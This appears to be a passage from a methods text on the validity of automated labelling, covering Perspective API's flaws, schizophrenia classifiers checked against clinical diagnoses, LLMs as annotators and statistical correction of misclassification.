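Perspective API is the best-documented example of a score that many people assumed measured what its name says. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 18 are general critiques. In another 83, researchers mainly evaluated the API, often as a baseline for their own classifiers. In the remaining 140, they used it as an instrument: 50 measured online discussion, 29 filtered training data for language models, and 61 evaluated language models. Errors in the scores could directly affect the findings of those 140 papers.

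Perspective API publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave the discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for annotators required only one of these conditions.

Suppose annotators read 100 posts. Twenty are rude and would drive someone away. Another 15 are rude but would drive nobody away, such as a grumpy joke about the timetable. Five are polite but would drive someone away, such as a calm post telling newcomers that their opinions aren't wanted. Only the first 20 are toxic under the public definition, which requires both properties, but all 40 are toxic under the annotators' instructions, which require either one. A model that reproduced every label would have a test accuracy of 100%, yet half of its flags would be wrong by the definition its users had read.

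The second condition is also a prediction about behaviour, and Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence against it. In one experiment, people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. Toxic conversations on Twitter also tend to attract more replies than others. This is good evidence that toxic posts do not drive people away on average, but weaker evidence about any one discussion, because the person a post insults may leave while several others arrive to watch. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the reader, so a definition that treats it as a property of the text is mistaken.

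Perspective API also gives separate scores for threats, insults, identity attacks, profanity and severe toxicity. Jigsaw defined each in one sentence, without explaining how they differ or whether together they make up toxicity. Annotators may find such categories hard to separate. Even when participants in a study by Kumar and colleagues all agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about its type, such as whether it was a threat or an insult.

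The program also lacks context that helps determine whether a remark is offensive. It scores a short text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what, so "Nice one, genius" gets the same score between friends as between strangers. Most classifiers of its time worked this way. As one would expect, the studies that Hartmann and colleagues review found that classifiers flagged people who were arguing against hateful remarks and missed hate speech that relies on background knowledge. The program also read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention.

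### What a score of 0.7 meant

VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* describes a score of this kind as the likelihood that someone will find a comment toxic. But Hartmann and colleagues report, citing Jigsaw's technical documentation, that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half of the texts were toxic, a proportion found in few real forums.

Suppose that 70% of the texts scoring 0.7 in such a balanced collection are toxic. If only 5% of the posts on a forum are toxic, but its toxic and harmless posts otherwise resemble those in the collection, about 11% of the posts scoring 0.7 would be toxic. A moderator could still use the scores to decide what to read first, because the order of the posts would not change, but a researcher who read 0.7 as a probability would greatly overestimate how likely a post is to be toxic.

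The scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model, without numbering the versions or publishing a list of changes. Pozzobon and colleagues, whose work Hartmann and colleagues discuss, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them with toxic text. Around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. The number counted as toxic fell by 49%, which implies that it was about 20,000 before. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark.

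The prompts had not changed, so unless Jigsaw had changed what it meant by toxicity, at least one version of the model was wrong about thousands of them. The later version may well have been better, and Hartmann and colleagues accept that a toxicity model needs updating as slurs and coded language change. The harm came from updating it without notice, because a researcher who scored posts as they appeared could have recorded a large fall in toxicity on a forum where nobody behaved differently.

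### Using the score for other constructs

Many researchers have used the toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models. Gervais and colleagues compared it with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Hartmann and colleagues report that the highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. A classifier would get this F1 if, for example, a third of its flags were correct and it found a third of the uncivil tweets.

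How bad this result is depends on how common incivility was. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, flagging every tweet would also give 0.33, as in the bus company's test set, and the scores would have been useless for finding uncivil tweets. If only a twentieth were uncivil, flagging every tweet would give about 0.10, and the scores would have helped considerably. In either case, a study that counted flagged tweets as uncivil would have been wrong about most of its flags, missed most of the incivility, or both. The result shows that researchers could not use toxicity scores to measure incivility without checking them first, but it does not show that Perspective API was bad at detecting toxicity, which is a different construct.

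Some developers removed texts that Perspective API flagged from a language model's training data, and researchers then used Perspective API to score what such models wrote. If Perspective API wrongly flags a dialect, the filter removes that dialect from the training data, and a model that never writes in it gets a good score. The evaluation can't reveal the mistake because it uses the same classifier as the filter. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want any future instrument to be independent of the systems it evaluates.

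### The case for Perspective API

Perspective API was free, fast and available in 18 languages at a time when most researchers could not have built anything comparable. Using the same tool let them compare results across studies, at least while the model stayed the same. Jigsaw published documentation, training data and its own findings about identity terms, which few companies do. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw disclosed so much, and that the amount of criticism does not show it was worse than tools nobody can inspect. They also say that their critique may neglect uses in which it worked well.

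Perspective API also outperformed the academic models when Tonneau and colleagues tested hate speech detectors under real-world conditions, though it still performed very poorly in absolute terms. One likely reason is that many academic models had learned from small collections full of search cues, like the football tweets. The comparison is a good argument for having chosen Perspective API over those models, but it is little evidence of validity, because a detector can outperform the others and still be poor.

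The tool's original purpose required less validity than researchers' later uses of it. A newspaper that only wants to predict its moderators' decisions can compare the scores with those decisions and choose a threshold that works, without defining toxicity. The evidence in the review is much stronger against using the scores to make claims about toxicity in general than against using them to sort a queue of comments.

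Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. After that, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to check an old result by scoring the texts again. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare new classifiers with the old scores. But the best way to find out which words the model relied on is to edit a text and score it again, which stored scores don't allow.

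A different program may still measure the same construct. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so its scores reflect much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model without changing its name, which is also a weakness of Perspective API.

### A check against clinical diagnoses

Critics can point to gaps between the definition of toxicity and the labels, but they have no independent record of which posts are toxic. Such a record exists for some other constructs. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues used one to test classifiers that detect schizophrenia from people's posts in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019).

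Researchers seldom have access to medical records, so they look for signs of a diagnosis on social media. Ernala and colleagues recreated three common methods with Twitter data. In the first, everyone who follows a schizophrenia support organisation is counted as having schizophrenia. In the second, everyone who writes that they have a diagnosis is counted. In the third, two psychiatrists read each such statement, along with the ten posts before it and the ten after, and keep only the statements they consider genuine. The team trained a classifier on each group, using similar Twitter users who showed no such sign for comparison.

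They also recruited 88 patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia through structured interviews, and 55 people whom clinicians had screened and found healthy. All shared their Facebook or Twitter archives. The team trained a fourth classifier on about 80% of this group and tested all four on the remaining 20 patients and nine healthy people. The middle column comes from cross-validation, in which a model repeatedly trains on most of its own dataset and predicts the rest.

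| How the researchers identified people with schizophrenia | Number in training | ROC AUC on the same kind of data | ROC AUC on the clinical group |
|---|---|---|---|
| They followed a support organisation | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| They wrote that they had a diagnosis | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| They wrote it and psychiatrists believed them | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinicians had diagnosed them | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

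The classifier with the best score on its own data did worst on the patients. A developer who had only the first three datasets would have chosen it.

The features each classifier relied on help explain this. The one trained on followers treated "mental health", "illness" and "stigma" as strong signs of schizophrenia and swearing as a sign of its absence, but the patients seldom wrote about mental health and some of them swore a lot. That classifier also flagged a healthy person who had joked about taking a "mental screenshot" of some notes. The classifier trained on statements the psychiatrists judged genuine missed a patient who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies. Ernala and colleagues conclude that these models had learned to recognise people who talk openly about schizophrenia and look for support on Twitter.

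The test included only 20 patients and nine healthy people. In 95% of tests this size, a classifier that scored everyone at random would have an ROC AUC between about 0.27 and 0.73. The results of 0.38 and 0.51 are therefore compatible with guessing, but also with some modest ability. The classifier with an AUC of 0.20 usually ranked healthy people above patients, probably not by chance. The fourth classifier's advantage is also less certain than it looks, because it classified 22 of the 29 people correctly, only two more than if it had called everyone a patient.

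The clinical group also differed from the Twitter users in that about 99% of its posts came from Facebook, where most of the patients had private accounts. The fourth classifier had trained on the same mixture of posts, which gave it an advantage unrelated to the quality of the diagnoses. Ernala and colleagues compared the language of the two platforms and found it very similar. But by the same kind of measure, the posts of the support organisation's followers were also over 90% similar to the patients' posts, so this check is weak. A fairer test would compare diagnosed and undiagnosed people who all post publicly on Twitter.

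Even so, the experiment revealed a problem that agreement between annotators could not. The two psychiatrists agreed closely on which statements were genuine, with a kappa of 0.81, which is excellent by the usual standards. A classifier trained on their labels also did well on similar data, but neither result predicted how it would do on the patients. Perhaps everyone the psychiatrists believed did have schizophrenia, but people who announce a diagnosis write differently from people who don't. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* gives reasons to expect this: some patients do not believe their diagnosis, and others keep quiet about it for fear of stigma. The psychiatrists judged only statements from people who announced a diagnosis, so their agreement could not show how the others write.

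*A Collaborative Approach to Identifying Social Media Markers of Schizophrenia*, which introduced the psychiatrists' review, acknowledges that nobody can confirm a diagnosis from Twitter without the person's psychiatric history. A later review, *Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders*, found that most studies still lacked clinical diagnoses and reported good to excellent performance, while the two with clinical diagnoses reported the most cautious results.

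### Facts and judgements

Even if annotators all agreed that a person has schizophrenia or that a program runs an account, better evidence could prove them wrong. But people's reactions are part of what "offensive" means, because a remark that nobody could find offensive would not be offensive. Asking people is therefore the right way to measure offensiveness, though the difficulty is choosing whom to ask.

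| What the score should show | What could settle a disputed case | What annotators' labels are |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a program runs the account | Records of how the account operates | Guesses |
| Whether the writer has schizophrenia | A clinical examination and medical history | Guesses, unless the annotators examined the writer |
| Whether a post drives people away | What readers do after seeing it | Predictions |
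| Whether the forum's members find a post offensive | A survey of the members | Part of the answer, if the annotators represent the members |

The distinction is less sharp than it looks in the table. A diagnosis is itself a clinician's judgement, and psychiatrists revise their definitions of illnesses. But a diagnosis rests on interviews, medical history and later observation, which can show that it was mistaken.

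When a construct refers to a matter of fact, an instrument can eventually become better than the labels its makers started from. Cronbach and Meehl give the thermometer as an example. People first trusted it because its readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. They came to trust it more than touch after finding that it gave more regular results, such as nearly constant melting points for the same material. A bot detector could earn similar trust if its scores matched platforms' records of automated activity better than annotators' labels did.

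If "offensive" means that most members of the forum would object, the members as a group can't be wrong about what is offensive, except through slips or misread questions. A classifier therefore can't be more accurate than the whole group, though it can predict the group's reaction better than a small panel does.

More labels help only if they come from the people whose views the score is meant to measure. Suppose 30% of a social-media platform's members would object to a certain post, but 50% of the workers on a crowdwork site would. If the platform asks 200 randomly chosen members, its estimate will be within about seven percentage points of 30% in 95% of cases. If it asks 10,000 crowdworkers instead, its estimate will be more reliable in the sense that it would vary less from sample to sample, but it will be very close to 50%, which is wrong for the members.

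The labels also cannot determine whose reactions the score should measure. The company might care about all its members, only those who post, or the people whom a remark is about. If a joke concerns disabled passengers, and 10% of all members but 70% of disabled members object to it, both figures are correct, but they measure different constructs. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over such choices are disputes about values, and that developers should present them that way instead of leaving them hidden in the mathematics. The company could begin by publishing whose reactions its score is meant to predict, then ask a random sample of those people about a few hundred posts the model has already scored.

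## Language models that classify from a written instruction

Instead of training a classifier, the bus company could give a large language model a written instruction, or *prompt*, containing the company's definition of toxicity and one post, and ask for the answer "toxic" or "not toxic". The company would need no labelled examples to train on, and it could change its definition in an afternoon. It would still want human labels for a few hundred posts, but only to check the model's answers.

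### What determines the answer

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Its score for post x is therefore

P_θ("toxic" | prompt, x),

where θ stands for the model's internal settings. The developer fixed those settings before the company wrote its prompt, so nothing in the model's training compared its answers with the labels of the company's annotators.

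Developers usually set θ in two stages. The first, *pretraining*, trains the model to predict words, using cross-entropy loss. Most trained classifiers also start from this stage. If pretraining worked perfectly, the score would be the proportion of texts beginning with the prompt and post that continue with "toxic". This proportion averages people's judgements, like the label distribution of a pool of annotators, but its weights depend on whose writing the developer collected. In the second stage, developers train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which favours the kinds of answer those raters like. Nobody can tell from the prompt how much this changes the score.

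The finished model therefore approximates an interpretation of "toxic" to which many writers and raters contributed, along with the developer, rather than the label distribution of any labelling process that the company could describe or repeat. The prompt moves that interpretation towards the company's definition by an unknown amount.

Researchers can still test whose labels a model's answers resemble. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compares GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini with annotators of different genders, races and levels of education. The models agreed more often with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more often with non-white annotators in one toxicity dataset. Within each dataset, all three models agreed more with the same groups, so the pattern may come from the annotators or the task rather than from bias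 in the models. For example, a group can agree more with every model because its members answered more carefully.

Agreement with the annotators is better evidence for a prompted model than for one trained on their labels. The advantage shrinks if the company tries twenty prompts and keeps the one whose outputs best match the annotators' labels, or if the pretraining text included a public test set with its labels.

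### Whether the model uses the definition

Social scientists write their definitions and labelling rules in a codebook. According to *Codebook LLMs* (2024), a language model given a full codebook may still rely on the general idea of a category it learned in pretraining. If so, a model given the company's definition, "a comment that most members of this forum would find offensive", might label comments much as it would if given only the word "toxic".

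In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested how well four small open models could identify what one political actor did to another in a news report. They gave the models category names alone, names with short definitions, or names with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. With 15 categories, the average macro-F1 rose from 0.457 with names alone to 0.574 with definitions and 0.633 with the fullest guidance, so the models used some of the guidance. With two categories, conflict and cooperation, the fullest guidance raised it only from 0.893 to 0.914. A model can evidently do well on broad, familiar categories like these, or like toxicity, without any definition, so a high score on them doesn't show that it followed one.

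Reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21.2% of the answers on 312 examples, although every definition stayed the same. He and colleagues also reassigned the names to different definitions, so that the definition of a protest, for instance, appeared under the name "mobilize". The models did poorly, as one would expect if they relied on the names. But parts of the prompt still used the old names, which could have confused a model that was following the definitions. Larger models may cope better with these changes.

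### Seven versions of the same sentence

A researcher who compares hate speech against different groups needs the model to measure hate speech in the same way for each group, a requirement called *measurement invariance*. A model can fail this requirement and still have high overall accuracy if its few errors nearly all concern one group.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, wrote test sentences that suit this question. They interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then devised 29 tests, each for one kind of hateful or harmless expression. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Many sentences come from templates such as "I hate [group]", and 421 templates are used identically for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators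 labelled each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the sentence and all others from the same template. They also avoided humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. The 3,728 remaining sentences are therefore much clearer than ordinary posts.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song gave these sentences to four recent models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The prompt named hate speech but did not define it. The models had balanced accuracies above 0.95, yet some of their answers changed, as mentioned earlier. To find out which groups accounted for these changes, Wang and Song calculated an *excess error* for each group. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women but catches the other six versions, that template adds 1 to the total for women. If it misses all seven, the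 template adds 0, so a sentence that is hard whichever group it mentions does not raise any group's excess error. The excess error is the average over all the templates.

For hateful sentences about women, the excess miss rate was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4, 4.4 for DeepSeek, 1.6 for GLM and 0.6 for MiniMax, though MiniMax's excess could be chance. Hy4's excess amounts to about 27 extra misses in 325 hateful templates. Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening" but flagged the same sentence about every other group.

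Raw error rates are misleading to compare across groups because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, for only some groups. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but eight of the 13 wrong flags on sentences about Black people were on reclaimed slurs. On the templates that the groups share, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points.

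Röttger and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2020. A BERT model trained on about 25,000 tweets classified 35% of the template sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. Wang and Song infer that the weakness is structural because it has persisted through such large changes in technology. The evidence for this is thin, because the gap seems to depend on the model. In 2020, Perspective API's score for identity attacks was right about 80% of the time for all seven groups, and a second BERT model did worst on sentences about disabled people.

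Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. Both remaining gaps are clearly above zero, so the definition did not close the gap. Wang and Song also say that it left the gap unchanged, but the data can't establish that, because the 95% interval for DeepSeek's change runs from a fall of 4.1 points, nearly the whole gap, to a rise of 0.5.

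The definition made Hy4 worse on immigrants, raising its excess from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of its answers included the explanation that the definition does not list immigrants, but Röttger and colleagues had counted them under national origin, which is listed. A company should test its definition on every group it means to protect, since a model may apply the wording more literally than the definition's author did.

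Each answer came with a short reason. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the sentence about women but caught other versions. In 22 of these, it described the sentence about women as personal, or denied that it targeted a group, while describing another version as an attack on a protected group. These reasons could explain the gap, but they are weaker evidence than the effect of changing one word. As Wang and Song acknowledge, the reasons a model states may not show how it decided. Their prompt asked for the label before the reason, so a model that answered in that order had already given the label when it explained it. Almost any defence of "non-hateful" would also have to deny that the sentence attacks a group.

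All four models gave the wrong answer on the same 26 sentences, compared with about 2.7 expected if their errors were independent. Twenty-four of these sentences abused an individual or another unprotected target, as in "You are human garbage", and the models called them hateful. The models apparently use a broader meaning of hate speech than HateCheck does, which is hardly a mistake when the prompt gives no definition. The researchers tried the definition only on the 421 shared templates, so we don't know whether it would have corrected these answers.

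HateCheck's sentences are short and artificial, and they have been public for years, so the models' pretraining data may include them. All four models come from Chinese companies. The gap could be larger or smaller on real posts or with other models.

### How the models compare with people

Some apparent errors by language models are errors in the human labels. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a review of 46 texts about the minimum wage on which GPT-4o and o3-mini had disagreed with annotators. In many of them, the annotators were wrong. Correcting these labels would raise GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%, but reviewing only the disagreements can't lower a model's score. The paper calls the 91% conclusion premature because nobody had rechecked the texts on which the models and annotators agreed.

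Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, do not assume that either the human or the model labels are right. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies and wrote a codebook for each task. They labelled 100 texts per study themselves, without discussing them, and gave the same texts and codebooks to 13 language models. They also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who labelled 20 texts each.

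In the seven studies where the three researchers agreed best, their Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven studies, the researchers' alpha averaged 0.28, and those models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44. Crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less than the models did in both groups. When the team rewrote one vague codebook, agreement among the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved as well.

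Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. In the studies with better agreement, the models matched one researcher's label 89% of the time when the other two agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when they did not.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that models and attentive people are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that one cannot distinguish them by their patterns of agreement. When a model and a person disagree, either may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow both answers. If models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, and both struggle with the same texts, there is little reason to assume that the person is right.

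This is a good argument against preferring human labels automatically, but equal agreement does not imply equal accuracy. Suppose each of the bus company's annotators mislabels a random 10% of posts. Two annotators will then agree on 82% of posts. A model that gets every post in one dialect wrong and all other posts right will also agree with each annotator on 82% if the dialect makes up 10% of the posts.

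Such a model would often contradict annotators who agree with each other, so checking which texts cause the disagreement would help to expose it. Nakamura and colleagues checked this and found that, in the studies with better agreement, the models disagreed with one researcher on 34% of the texts that the other two labelled differently and 11% of the texts they labelled the same. The pattern is weaker than those rates suggest, because any two researchers gave the same label to about 87% of texts. Roughly two thirds of the disagreements between a model and one researcher therefore fell on texts where the other two agreed. Some of those texts were probably ambiguous too, since two people can agree by chance, and sometimes the third researcher also disagreed with the other two.

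The study also does not establish how models compare with trained experts, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge. In spotting emotive rhetoric, the task closest to emotion labelling, the researchers agreed with each other no more than chance (alpha = −0.02), so a model that matches them has not achieved much.

### Tests for replacing an annotator

A company that wants to replace its annotators with a model needs to know whether the model's agreement with them could be luck. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose leaving out one annotator at a time and comparing how well the model and that person match the remaining annotators. Suppose Ann is left out, and the model does at least as well as she does on 85% of posts, while she does at least as well as the model on 80%, with ties counting for both. The company chooses an allowance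 for the model's lower cost, say 10 points, and tests whether 85% is reliably above 80% minus 10 points. It repeats this for every annotator, and the model passes overall if it passes this test for at least half of them. The paper tested six models on ten datasets, whose annotators ranged from crowdworkers to experts, and for nine of the datasets at least one model passed.

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replace one annotator's labels with the model's and test whether agreement between annotators (alpha) stays about the same. GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings but failed on fact-checking, even though alpha there moved only from 0.098 to 0.100. A failure may therefore mean only that the data vary too much to settle the question. The pass is not strong evidence either, because alpha among the people rating the films was only 0.199. The calculation also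 treats repeated resamples of the same 100 films as new data, so drawing more resamples makes the result look more certain.

Both tests require the same people to label all the texts, which crowdworkers seldom do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their test repeatedly draws a sample of texts with three human answers each, replaces one of the three with the model's answer, and compares the two alphas. If α_h is the alpha with human answers only, the model passes when the alpha of the mixed answers is reliably above

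α_h − 0.1 × (1 − α_h).

The threshold is 0.45 when α_h is 0.50 and 0.89 when α_h is 0.90, so the test allows a smaller drop below α_h when people agree more. When α_h is below about 0.1, even random answers can pass, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test unless α_h is at least 0.2.

Eighteen models were tested on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. The result depended mainly on the dataset. No model passed on the hate speech dataset or on one about loneliness. On the loneliness dataset, replacing one answer in three lowered alpha from 0.90 to 0.61 at best.

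A pass shows that a model's labels are consistent with those of a particular pool of annotators. Omar and colleagues point out that the test can't detect mistakes the model shares with those annotators. The test also favours a model that always gives the most common answer, much as the comparison with individual annotators favoured the GoEmotions model. Adding the model raised agreement in 49 of the 71 passes.

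A model can therefore pass even if its labels don't reflect a minority's view. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed for the annotators as a whole, but when the researchers tested 13 demographic groups separately, three of the four failed among Latinx annotators. These failures are a reason to look more closely, but they show only that the test could not establish that the models were good enough. Even a model with a 95% chance of passing in each group would fail at least one of 13 independent tests about half the time.

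### Why a vote keeps shared mistakes

The company might take the majority answer of several models, but as with annotators, this works well only if they err independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far they do, using models that had to pick the better of two answers to a question. If n models have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their effective number is

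n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five open models, each given two prompts, produced ten sets of judgements with an average correlation of 0.21. At that correlation, the average error rate of the ten sets is as uncertain as that of about 3.5 independent models. That number doesn't predict how accurate a vote among them will be.

The most accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and averaged 92% accuracy on 400 questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of the three would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right 93% of the time. On 300 questions about safety, the majority vote was 68% accurate, slightly below the three models' average of 71%.

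*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were almost as correlated within one company as between companies, so using models from several companies may not help much. Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent. The mixed group's vote was better than the three strong models' vote on the safety questions, at 71%, but worse on the other set, at 91.5%.

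In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a shared mistake looks the same in a vote as a correct consensus.

The best argument for voting is that a company without labels doesn't know which model is best. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) had 11 models label news topics, film reviews, encyclopedia entries and scientific citations. The vote never beat the best model, but it usually came close. However, a model's agreement with the vote was a poor guide to whether it was the best. On news topics, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human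 labels best, at 91%, but only one other model agreed with the vote less often, so a company that dropped models for disagreeing with the majority could have dropped the best one.

On HateCheck, a vote could catch many of the sentences about women that Hy4 missed, because the other models caught most of them. It would still call "You are human garbage" hateful, since all four models do. Nakamura and colleagues recommend sending people the texts on which models disagree, which is a sensible use of limited time. They also recommend labelling a small random sample by hand first. The company should do this too, because reviewing disagreements won't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

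## What labelling error does to counts and comparisons

A random sample labelled by hand can also correct the statistics that researchers calculate from a model's labels. These statistics can be badly wrong even when the model is accurate.

Suppose 2% of the posts on a platform are hateful, and a classifier catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other posts. Out of 100,000 posts, it flags 1,600 of the 2,000 hateful ones and 4,900 of the remaining 98,000. A researcher who counts the flags will report that 6.5% of posts are hateful, more than three times the true figure, even though the classifier labels 94.7% of posts correctly. Other posts outnumber hateful ones by 49 to 1, so even a low rate of false flags produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

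Let p be the true share of hateful posts, s the share of hateful posts that the classifier catches, and f the share of other posts that it flags. The share it reports is

q = ps + (1 − p)f.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

Here this is (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 2%. Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect medical tests.

When hateful posts are rare, the corrected figure depends heavily on f. If the researcher assumes that f is 5%, the corrected figure will be 0.7% if f is really 4%, and 3.3% if it is really 6%. To estimate f to within one percentage point, the researcher would need a random sample of about 1,800 posts that aren't hateful. Error rates from a published test set may not help, because they were measured on other posts.

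### Comparing groups and years

Labelling errors cancel out only partly in a comparison, and only if the error rates are the same on both sides.

| Situation | Truly hateful | Hateful posts caught | Other posts flagged | Reported as hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2% | 80% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Hate doubles, same error rates | 4% | 80% | 5% | 8.0% |
| Hate stays the same, more false flags | 2% | 80% | 8% | 9.4% |
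| Hate doubles, fewer false flags | 4% | 80% | 2% | 5.1% |

If the error rates stay constant, the classifier's figure rises by less than a quarter when hate doubles. If false flags become more common, perhaps because of new slang, the figure rises sharply even though the amount of hate has not changed. If they become less common, the figure can fall even when hate has doubled. To correct the figures in the last two cases, the researcher needs separate values of s and f for each year.

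For example, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, used Perspective API to score German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and machine translations of them into English. The median toxicity score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Translation hardly changed the scores of Italian tweets, so it doesn't generally lower toxicity scores. A few exact scores also made up more than 10% of the German total, which suggests a fault in the model. Nogara and colleagues estimate that a platform using the scores would moderate about four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. They also mention an earlier study that used Perspective API and found German messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones. Their experiment doesn't establish which language's scores are right, but comparing scores between the two languages is unreliable either way.

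Similar errors can affect studies of what toxicity correlates with. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) compared Perspective API's labels with human labels on 448,000 news comments from Civil Comments. The API matched 92% of the human labels, but it was more likely to wrongly flag comments that disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. When the researchers used the API's labels to study how toxicity relates to likes and identity disclosure, they found a small negative relationship between likes and toxicity that did not appear with the human labels.

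TeBlunthuis and colleagues explain that classifier errors can create misleading relationships as well as hide real ones. Researchers sometimes tolerate the errors because they expect them only to hide relationships, which is true of random errors in a simple linear regression with one explanatory variable, but not in general. If a study controls for toxicity using labels with random errors, for example, it will remove only part of toxicity's influence, and the rest may look like the effect of some other variable. In their review of 48 studies that used text classifiers, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for misclassification.

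### Correcting the predictions with a random sample

A study that compares years, languages and kinds of user would need many separate estimates of s and f. *Design-based supervised learning* avoids this by correcting the value for each post. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace the label of post i with

Ỹ_i = g_i + (R_i/π_i)(Y_i − g_i).

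Here g_i is a prediction of the human label Y_i for post i. R_i is 1 if someone labelled the post by hand and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the chance that the researcher selects the post for hand labelling.

Suppose there are four posts, A, B, C and D, and the researcher picks two at random, so each post's probability of being picked, π, is 1/2. The model labels A and B hateful. An annotator would label only A hateful. The researcher happens to pick B and C.

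| Post | Prediction | Human label | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Not collected | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 + 2 × (0 − 1) = −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 + 2 × (0 − 0) = 0 |
| D | 0 | Not collected | 0 |

The average corrected value is 0%, while the average prediction is 50% and the annotator's figure would be 25%. B counts twice because each labelled post also represents one unlabelled post. Of the six possible pairs, the three that include B give an estimate of 0% and the other three give 50%, so the estimates average 25%, matching the annotator's figure. This works for any predictions, because R_i/π_i averages 1, so g_i cancels out and leaves Y_i. A single estimate from four posts is nearly useless, but the errors largely cancel in a larger sample.

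*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, does almost the same thing for an average. It takes the model's average over all the posts and subtracts the average amount by which the model exceeds the human labels in the sample. For the platform, that would be about 6.5% − 4.5% = 2%. With N posts altogether and n labelled by hand, the 95% margin of error is

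1.96 × √(σ²_(g−Y)/n + σ²_g/N),

where σ²_(g−Y) is the variance of the difference between prediction and human label, and σ²_g is the variance of the predictions. The table applies this to the 100,000 posts, assuming that the researcher labels 1,000 of them correctly.

| Method | Estimate, on average | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the model's flags | 6.5% | ±0.15 points |
| Using only the 1,000 hand labels | 2.0% | ±0.87 points |
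| Correcting the flags | 2.0% | ±1.41 points |
| Correcting flags with a reduced weight | 2.0% | ±0.79 points |

Counting the flags gives the narrowest margin of error, but the estimate is biased. Correcting the flags removes the bias, but the resulting estimate is less precise than one that ignores the classifier. The classifier misclassifies 5.3% of posts when only 2% are hateful, so its flags add more noise than information.

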